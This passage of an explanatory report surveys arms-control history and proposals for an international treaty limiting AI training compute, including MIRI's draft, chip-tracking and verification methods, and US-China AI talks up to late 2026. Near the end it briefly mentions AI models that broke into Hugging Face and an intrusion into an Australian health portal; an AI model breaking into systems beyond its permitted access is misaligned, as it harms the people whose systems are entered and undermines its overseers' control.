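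Suppose inspectors raise the chance of detection to 80%. The watching state must still promise the other a little over 7 of the 10 they save, so it keeps less than 3. If inspectors also discover weaknesses that would improve the watching state's prospects in a war by more than 3, it does better to break the deal and attack. The other state can foresee this and will refuse inspections, even if it has nothing to hide.

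A country may resist arms inspections if it fears that its rivals will use the findings against it. Coe and Vaynman think this happened in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors because he believed the United States would use their findings to overthrow him. His obstruction then made other governments suspect that he still had forbidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weakness, while France would not accept broad limits without inspections. The great powers could agree to limit battleships because their spies could check how many the others were building.

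Historians cannot always tell from the records whether a government really feared espionage or used it as an excuse to keep arming. Coe and Vaynman's explanation also gives domestic politics less weight than many historians would. But it fits a wide range of cases, including the failure of 1946, and explains why the Cold War powers mostly limited weapons they could count from space.

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), ask which technologies make this problem worse. They classified 24 military technologies by whether the military version is easy to tell from the civilian one, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two versions are hard to tell apart, and they see more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

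| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles. Checking creates few problems. | Warships and aircraft. States can agree if they check from a distance or limit access. |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology. States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons. States have reached almost no agreements. |

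Some researchers use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are hard to limit by agreement because their military and peaceful uses look alike and they share equipment with many other activities. A satellite that clears debris with a net could also capture an enemy satellite, for example, and inspectors who wanted to know its purpose would have to examine equipment that armies and companies use for many other things. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on limits to anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War.

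Vaynman and Volpe scored the technologies themselves, which is hard to do without being influenced by knowing which agreements succeeded. They claim only that technology matters alongside politics. Chemical plants seem to present both of the problems Vaynman and Volpe describe, since they serve much of the economy and can make weapons and harmless products with similar equipment, yet governments accepted inspections of them. Rules that let sites hide unrelated equipment from inspectors probably helped, as did a list of chemicals that told inspectors what to look for. Technical methods like these can make a difficult agreement possible, as covering warheads did under START.

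Politics can change faster than technology. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can give adversaries an opportunity to limit weapons. Naomi Egel and Vaynman also argued in War on the Rocks in 2021 that rivals don't have to improve their relations before agreeing to limits. The 1972 agreements fit their argument, since the superpowers signed them while the United States was bombing North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union was arming.

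### Who decides, and who pays?

Wasil and colleagues compared the chemical and biological weapons conventions with the IAEA, the START treaties and the Wassenaar Arrangement. They found that the two inspection agencies, the IAEA and the OPCW, give extra influence to countries with advanced industries and spread the remaining seats among regions. The IAEA's board has 35 members, 13 of them chosen for their nuclear expertise, and the OPCW's council reserves seats for countries with large chemical industries. This keeps the governments with the most to lose involved, but it also gives them more power to protect themselves and their allies.

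Decision rules can matter more than the number of seats. Since it invaded Ukraine, Russia has used the Wassenaar Arrangement's unanimity rule to obstruct updates to the shared export lists. The other members cannot expel it, and have coordinated some controls outside the arrangement. Under the OPCW's rules, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds vote also prevents a single government from blocking a decision. States are less willing to accept such rules when their own security is at stake.

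Most of these bodies also offer members something useful. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear energy, and the OPCW trains chemists and emergency workers. These benefits encourage small states to join but are probably worth too little to influence a great power.

Wasil and colleagues consider verification essential, whereas the meta-analysis found no benefit from oversight or transparency. Both can be right if detecting violations helps only when it leads to a response. In Syria, the inspections were good but the response to them was weak. Members of the Montreal Protocol could refuse to trade with countries that stayed out, and had money to help members that struggled to comply. The START treaties had no court to impose penalties, but either side could respond to cheating by building more missiles.

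Voluntary promises may have even less effect. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment of health personnel* examined a code intended to stop rich countries from recruiting too many doctors and nurses from poor ones. Four years after governments adopted the code, most of the officials and experts questioned in four rich countries said it had not significantly changed policy.

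### What the successes have in common

In most of the successful agreements, the countries that mattered could do without what they gave up. They had substitutes for CFCs and blinding lasers, and the United States had already decided to scrap most of its chemical weapons. When the superpowers limited their missiles, each kept enough to destroy the other. The rules were usually clear enough to make violations easy to recognise, and other countries could often detect them without learning many unrelated secrets. Where states had a strong reason to cheat, the agreement also needed a believable response, such as a loss of trade or a matching military build-up. An earlier analysis of health treaties by Hoffman and Røttingen identifies another condition, organised supporters. The ozone treaty had them among scientists, environmental groups and eventually manufacturers.

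These conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in sixteen ways, and the four agreements compared here cover at most four of those combinations. The conditions also tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which ones matter. For example, CFCs had substitutes, but they were also easy to detect and mostly made by a few companies, so any of these conditions, or some mix of them, could equally well explain why the agreement on CFCs succeeded.

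Comparing more treaties adds less evidence than their number suggests, because the treaties are not independent. The chemical weapons inspectors copied methods from the IAEA, and the chemical and biological bans both drew on a much older horror of poison. Researchers also know much more about agreements that governments signed than about those they considered and abandoned. Some of the abandoned agreements may also have had clear rules, cheap substitutes and good verification, in which case these conditions are less reliable predictors of success than they appear.

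## What would an agreement limiting computing contain, and could it be checked?

Most proposals for an agreement on advanced computing borrow from earlier weapons agreements, and they differ mainly in whom they restrain. Some would bind every country, and others would put pressure on countries that don't join. One relies on threats instead of an agreement. Under any of them, governments would need to know what their rivals are using chips for.

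### An agency, a club, a laboratory or a threat

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an agency modeled on the IAEA. It would inspect AI projects above a certain size, audit them and test whether they met safety standards, so that companies could keep developing AI under common rules. But the IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, and the United States and China admit it only to civilian sites they have offered. An AI agency would have to inspect mainly those two countries, and either could veto any Security Council penalty.

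The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe has proposed a club of countries called "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s, which offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. According to Hatz, members would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together withhold chips and other essential inputs from countries that stay out. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager describe a related design, "NPT+", which would combine a ban on spreading the technology with norms for how its owners use it.

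A club gives countries a reason to join, which export controls do not. But it would divide the world into countries with and without the technology, a complaint made against the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1968. China is the harder problem. If it stays outside, the club would be little more than a new set of export controls, and China already makes some of its own chips. If it joins, the United States would have to let it buy chips that American officials want to deny it. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, the superpowers could agree on non-proliferation only once each was vulnerable to the other, and the major powers have no comparable shared understanding about AI.

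Governments could instead pool their most advanced work in a joint laboratory, as European countries did for particle physics at CERN. If nobody else were allowed to do such work, the race would end because the laboratory would have no competitors. The main difficulty is that governments would have to check that no rival project existed, as they would under a ban. The laboratory would also be building the systems that people fear, and if a government pulled out, staff from that country could take home what they had learned.

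Dan Hendrycks and colleagues would rely instead on the threat of sabotage, first by hacking and if necessary by bombing data centres. The threat needs no treaty, inspectors or trust. But a deterrent works best when both sides know what would trigger it. AI improves a little with each model, so neither side can say in advance which training run would justify an attack. If the trigger is unclear, a government may attack over ordinary research or wait until it is too late. Hatz also describes work by Baum and colleagues that uses deterrence to protect AI infrastructure, by threatening to retaliate against anyone who attacks it. If the United States and China both made that threat, sabotage would be much riskier and the threat of it less believable.

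### The draft treaty

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose leaders argue that building superintelligent AI with present methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles, with a commentary on each. The treaty would stop progress towards AI capable of destroying humanity until researchers know how to make it safe, which might take decades. People could keep using existing models.

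| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve the code and data in advance |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without notice |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 H100s together or networked | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

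These limits are low. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the maximum, and according to the commentary, between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the limits low because they do not know how much computing it takes to produce a dangerous model, and because they expect training methods to improve.

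Countries would have 120 days to find their larger clusters of chips and bring them into declared sites. They would then update their inventories every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips. The draft also restricts research on more efficient training, on training spread across unmonitored sites and on better AI chips. Governments would enforce this partly by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. The commentary estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to track a large share of them.

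Any country could join, but an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the coalition. Each council member would have a veto. A technical body would handle daily business, and its director could tighten the limits immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council could also amend the treaty without asking the other parties. This would let the rules keep up with the technology, but countries such as France and India, which regularly sit on the IAEA's board, would have no vote.

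A country that suspects cheating can ask for a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. However, the council must approve each inspection unanimously, so either of its two members could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council object. The draft partly makes up for the veto by putting permanent inspectors in declared sites, promising asylum to whistleblowers and letting the United States and China spy on each other to check compliance.

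Its enforcement terms go further than those of any existing arms treaty. Once the council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, require a country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. That party must state publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. The council reviews the action, but the party does not need its permission. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

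The article also applies to countries outside the treaty, which have made no such promise. One with nuclear weapons might treat an air strike on a data centre as the start of a war. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers doubt that it covers a danger that is neither an attack nor imminent.

The draft also tries to prevent a repeat of North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Before leaving, a country must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its larger clusters and its chipmaking equipment. If it refuses, the other parties must fall back on sanctions and force.

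Scher and colleagues accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign. The main objection to the treaty is that it would deny both governments the technology they most want in order to avert a danger they consider unlikely. A government that shared MIRI's estimate of the danger would need little persuading. The proposal therefore includes a gradual route, starting with a joint declaration by the two leaders and moving on to confidential exchanges about powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs.

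### From FLOP to days

The limit on unmonitored clusters determines how long a cheat would need to break the limit on training. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they achieve 40% of this. Sixteen of them then manage

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second

At that speed, 10^22 FLOP takes about 18 days and 10^24 FLOP takes nearly five years. The draft's commentary gives shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because it assumes 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles a chip's speed. Under either set of assumptions, the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could easily reach the first limit but would need years to reach the second.

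The same calculation gives very different results for larger clusters:

| H100s | Time for 10^22 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

The last column matters because other proposals set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing or verifying an agreement, four of which give numbers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would both ban training above 10^27 FLOP and require licences from 10^25. *A Narrow Path* would also limit a computer's speed to 10^19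 FLOP per second, equivalent to 10,000 H100s at full speed, and *Keep the Future Human* would limit it to 10^20, equivalent to 100,000.

A ban at 10^27 FLOP would have allowed Grok 4, while MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 would have stopped models that small companies now consider ordinary. The thousandfold gap reflects ignorance about how much computing makes a model dangerous. The higher limit is easier to check, because someone with 1,000 hidden chips would need about 80 years to break it but only a month to break MIRI's. But it leaves less room for error if dangerous abilities appear earlier than expected.

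### Chips and uranium

Leading AI chips are harder to make in secret than enriched uranium, which would help anyone trying to control them. Iraq, Iran and North Korea all hid enrichment work, but according to Koopmanschap and Barten, a factory for leading AI chips is currently too large and complex to build secretly. A few companies in a few countries supply the machines, memory and packaging, so governments could track almost every new chip from its origin. Unlike uranium, each chip can also carry a serial number and be designed to stop working when its licence expires.

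After chips leave the factory, they are in most respects harder to monitor than uranium. Inspectors can tell from radioactive traces that uranium was once at a site, but chips leave no such traces.

Inspectors can also learn something about a government's intentions from the uranium itself. Most power stations use fuel with 3–5% uranium-235, while a bomb usually needs about 90%, so measuring enrichment shows how far the material is from weapons use. AI chips have no equivalent property. The same H100 can answer a student's question and help train a forbidden model an hour later, and neither use changes the chip. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on how much material a country has and where it is, but chip inspectors would also have to find out what each large group of chips was doing.

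Inspectors would have to detect violations quickly. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of plutonium within about a month, but a data centre with 100,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's limit within half a day. Occasional visits would therefore be useless at the largest sites, and inspectors would need to be stationed there permanently or make forbidden training physically difficult.

Civilian demand makes limits on computing expensive. Companies have bought millions of AI chips and want to use them day and night, whereas hardly any business needs weapons-grade uranium. At the H100's original price, switching off 100,000 chips would leave $3.4 billion of equipment idle. But AI chips are usually out of date within a few years, while plutonium lasts for thousands. If inspectors could track all new chips, the untracked older ones would gradually matter less.

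The greatest difference is that a trained model is a file, which can be copied. A country that gives up its bombs has to build them again if it changes its mind, but if one copy of a model leaves the data centre, inspectors could seize every chip inside and the model would still be available. So controls on chips have to work before training finishes, or somebody has to guard the model for as long as it remains dangerous.

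### Finding the chips

Inspectors would first count new chips, recording each one at the factory and following it through testing, packaging and shipping until it was installed in a declared data centre. Counting the chips already sold is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could match 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips with the companies that owned them. They think further work would identify the owners of most of the rest but leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to ordinary companies, but 1% of them, or 10,000 chips, could perform 10^24 FLOP in three days.

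Knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is. The simple solution is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody removes any. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say this could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in.

A chip could also report its location remotely. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location. The method fails if somebody extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, and current chips may not protect that key well enough against a government.

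Next, inspectors would look for undeclared sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites of this size or larger. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres. In its test, it found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. This is a single study with very few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better.

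Electricity records are of limited help in identifying data centres, because smelters, paper mills and the 137 large cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified also use power steadily day and night. A site with 1,000 H100 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 uses no more power than millions of ordinary businesses.

These estimates assume that nobody is hiding chips. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a secret site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. In their comparison of methods, searching for hidden chips becomes hopeless well before the other tasks do. Inspectors can watch a known data centre of any size and track individual chips from the factory, but they cannot search every building in a country. This might be tolerable under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, which 10,000 hidden chips would need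 eight years to break, but the same chips could break MIRI's limit in three days.

### Checking a computation without seeing it

Inspectors inside a data centre have to find out what its chips are doing without learning the company's secrets. The numbers that make up a model may have cost billions of dollars to produce, and the training data may include private or military information.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in two. Inspectors must confirm that the jobs a data centre declares are really what it says they are, and that it is not running any others. They could do so with a form of bookkeeping:

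1. The operator records every job that the chips run and keeps the code and data needed to repeat it.
2. Inspectors choose parts of some jobs and run them again on a small computer that both sides have helped to secure. It tells them whether the results match, and nothing else.
3. Sensors measure electricity use or the traffic between chips, from which the inspectors estimate how much work the chips did in total.
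4. The inspectors subtract the declared work from the total. If what remains is too little for a forbidden training run, the operator passes.

Subtracting declared computing from the total is the weak point, because a small error in the total could hide a forbidden run. In a month, 100,000 H100 chips working at 40% of their top speed perform about 10^26 FLOP. An error of 1% in that total is 10^24 FLOP, which equals MIRI's limit. The IAEA has the same problem with measurement error at large plutonium plants. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, a 1% error would not matter, because it would take about 80 years of such errors to add up to a forbidden run.

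An alternative is to arrange the chips so that they cannot train a large model. During training, chips must constantly exchange corrections to the model's numbers, which requires much faster links than sending text to and from users. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones leading out. Each group could answer questions, but the groups could not easily train together. Inspectors would have to check only the cables, not the code. In 1946 Oppenheimer and his colleagues similarly hoped to "denature" reactor fuel so that it could produce power but not readily be used in bombs, but they were wrong about the physics. Slow links obstruct training with current methods, but a better method might need to send less data.

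Chips could also keep their own records. Some already have security features that check the software being loaded or protect data during processing, and engineers could develop these into a tamper-proof log. China would then have to trust logs made by chips designed by an American company. Since its regulators have questioned Nvidia about the security of the H20, they would probably want to examine the design first. Monitoring devices placed beside the chip may be easier to accept, because both countries can help build them.

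The oldest verification methods rely on people. Someone who works on a secret project may report it, or contradict a colleague in an interview. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and espionage as three of their six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle expose a violation on its own. These three methods need no new technology, but nobody can say in advance how well they will work, because that depends heavily on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

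| Method | What it can show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, counting and cameras | How many chips are at a known site | Ready, if governments allow it |
| Satellite images and power records | Where large sites are | In use |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and espionage | Secret sites, chips or projects | Ready, but with uncertain results |
| Switching chips off | That no computation is taking place | Ready, but expensive |
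| Slow links between groups of chips | That a site cannot easily train large models | Close to existing technology, but untested against a determined cheat |
| Remote location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Possible, but today's chips may not be secure enough |
| Repeating declared jobs | That a declared job is genuine | Research |
| Network and power sensors | That no large job is missing from the records | Research |
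| Secure records kept by the chip | What software a chip ran | Some parts exist, the rest is research |

Scher and Thiergart wrote in late 2024 that most verification methods needed years of research, but thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years. Baker and colleagues expected cheaters to get around the technical layers until research made substantial progress. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still described the methods for controlling known chips as unfinished. All of them favour more work on verification, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate its failings, but they might be too optimistic about how soon research could fix them.

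An agreement signed now would have to rely on inspectors, cameras, cables and off switches. These suit a near-total ban on large training runs better than a system that licenses them. Under a ban, inspectors only need to establish that a site is not training anything large. If governments allow a model only if it passes safety tests, inspectors also have to confirm that the company released the same model it tested, which requires technology that is still in development. They must also confirm that the tests would reveal the danger, which requires a better science of testing.

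### Why a fixed limit weakens

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The MIRI draft uses an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. If the factor is g, the number of years until a run of 10^24 FLOP can produce a model as good as Grok 4, which took 500 times as much, is

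log 500 / log g

This gives 5.7 years if g is 3, 2.7 years if it is 10, and 1.5 years if it is 60. How long a fixed limit would remain useful depends on which estimate is most accurate.

The estimates vary partly because researchers have to infer progress from incomplete data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common scale of ability and checks its estimates by looking for newer models that match an older one with less compute. Few models qualify, and many companies do not publish how much compute they used. Progress is also uneven. According to one estimate in the MIRI commentary, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

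An authority could lower the limit each year to keep up. If the limit fell by a factor of three each year, MIRI's 10^24 FLOP would become about 4 × 10^21 after five years. Sixteen unmonitored chips could perform that much computation in about a week, so the authority would also have to lower the limit on clusters and search for ever smaller ones. *The Closing Window* warns that controlling compute would probably become impossible if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. Small machines would then be too common to control, the same difficulty that made American officials raise their export limits in the 1990s.

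This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as hardware, although Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Without such restrictions, the hardware limits would stop being effective at a time nobody can predict. But a ban on research is much harder to check than a ban on large machines, because a few people with ordinary computers can work on a new method, and a published idea is as hard to recall as a published model. A limit on compute might itself slow this research, because scientists need large machines to test whether a method works at scale. Nobody knows by how much, and how long any agreement could last depends heavily on this.

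Developers may also learn to divide a training run among many distant sites. Training now works best in one place because the chips need fast links. Scher and Thiergart expect that, as methods improve, sites with a few thousand chips each could carry out a large run together. Inspectors might then have to watch sites that would be harmless on their own. Better tracking of chips would help because it doesn't depend on spotting large buildings. Chips sold before the agreement began would remain a problem until they wore out.

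Limits on training also miss much of what happens after it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes three ways to get more from a finished model. Its owner can let it compute for longer before it answers. A developer can use its output to train a smaller model that performs almost as well. A developer can also fine-tune it, which means briefly training it further for a particular purpose, and this typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. The paper quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted". That criticism is fair for a law with a fixed threshold, but less so for a treaty like MIRI's, which can change its thresholds within days and also covers chips and further training.

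Even that treaty lets companies keep running existing models, on the assumption that those models are not dangerous. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that no existing AI seemed able to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially just by running. They warned that if one could, governments would also have to control the running of models, using more intrusive measures. The assumption is weaker now, since METR has found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. An agreement that limited only new training would also let the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 keep running.

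## What have governments agreed on advanced AI so far?

By early December 2026, no international agreement limited how much computing power anyone could own or use to train an AI model. Governments had negotiated a human rights treaty on AI, signed several non-binding declarations and set up a scientific panel at the United Nations. The United States and China had also agreed to create a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, President Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but neither government had published any.

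### Rules with legal force

The first treaty devoted to AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The 46 members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, negotiated it with the EU and eleven other countries. These included the United States, Japan and Israel, but not China.

Each party must make sure that its public authorities, and companies acting for them, respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they develop or use AI. It must also have ways to assess a system's risks, offer remedies to people whose rights a system violates, and assign supervision to an independent body. For other private companies, a party can apply the same rules or choose "other appropriate measures".

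The convention's exemptions cover most of what concerns people about advanced computing. The convention does not apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to AI that protects their national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet in use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. Most large training runs fall under this research exemption.

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. By the end of 2025 more than a dozen countries and the EU had signed, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but too few had ratified. Entry into force would make little difference to advanced computing, because the convention sets no limit on hardware or training, and its main check on parties is that they must report to a conference of the other parties. It requires each party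 to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but leaves the decision to that party.

The EU's AI Act is stricter, though it is a law for 27 allied countries and not an agreement between rivals. It also applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Training Grok 4 took about 50 times that much. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, and can be fined if it doesn't. A developer that carries out these duties may train a model of any size, so the threshold does not cap computing.

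### Promises at the summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the danger together but did not commit to any specific measures to reduce it.

The Seoul summit in May 2024 came closest to setting a limit, although the promises came from companies. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, said they would define the level of risk they considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. But each company sets its own level and judges for itself whether a model has reached it, and a company that is losing to a rival can change the level.

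At a meeting in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance warned the meeting that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and Britain complained that the statement contained too little about national security.

Both countries were again among the signatories at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, where nearly 90 countries and organisations endorsed a declaration. It is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI and relies on voluntary initiatives. At the same summit Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. This did not contradict the declaration, which imposed no obligations.

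Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled, while the subject moved from catastrophic danger to access and growth. The summits probably achieved more through a side project, a network of government institutes that test AI models. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched the network in November 2024 and have run joint tests, but China is not a member.

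### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies, both restricted to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Each year it summarises research on AI's risks and benefits, but it has no mandate to tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting at which governments, companies and others discuss policy. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

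When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat said the panel went well beyond what the UN should be doing.

A scientific panel could still change what governments are willing to sign by giving them a shared estimate of the danger. But governments would have to trust the people who produce the estimate, and the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, voted against this panel.

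### What Washington and Beijing have both announced

The United States and China made their clearest joint statement on AI in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima. The White House and the Chinese foreign ministry both reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side defined control, so a president could still order a strike because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles. The commitment also required little of either government, since neither is known to have wanted to let a machine make this decision. But both published it in almost the same words, so neither can easily deny having made it.

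After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and scientists had shaped the first such talks, under Biden, but trade negotiators were now coordinating the subject, according to Fudan University. Trade negotiators are a fairly reliable channel because they meet often, but they also deal with tariffs and chips, so either government could hold up safety talks to win concessions on other issues.

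At the Washington summit in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced it. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which also describes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. China calls the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

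The governments have not said publicly when either of them would have to use the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough, or what each side would tell the other. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different answers:

- Paul Triolo thought one likely trigger was an AI agent that breaks into websites or other online resources in either country.
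- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher bar of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If an incident affected the systems that control nuclear weapons, she thought word should quickly reach both presidents.

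The choice of threshold matters because OpenAI's intrusion into an Australian health portal would meet Triolo's test if it happened in China, but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold would give the two governments practice using the channel before a crisis, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that they need a habit of talking. But a low threshold would also require each government to tell a rival about many embarrassing failures. Triolo thinks the channel could be useful when relations are tense, but that its survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

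Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated the channel, said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to also include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was an American expectation, and neither government has announced that such an exchange has taken place.

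### What happened in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". It attributes only to Xi the view that they should coordinate more closely on AI safety and keep AI under human control. It does not mention guardrails or military decisions.

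KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes Trump as telling reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". These remarks describe a plan to reach an agreement rather than a finished one, and Trump did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

Bessent was more specific in a television interview, but inconsistent. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says the presidents agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would forbid a ship's defences from firing automatically at an incoming missile, which navies have allowed for decades, while the second would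 permit that and probably much more.

| Understanding | American source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Official account of the meeting | Official account of the meeting |
| A dialogue on AI (May and September 2026) | White House fact sheet | Foreign ministry statement |
| A channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | White House fact sheet | Government announcement |
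| Closer coordination on AI safety (November 2026) | No official account by 20 November | Official account, as Xi's view |
| Joint guardrails (November 2026) | Trump's remarks to reporters | Not in the official account |
| Humans involved in major military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent's interview | Not in the official account |

On 20 November, NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that the United States had not yet published its own account of the talks. Eight days later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

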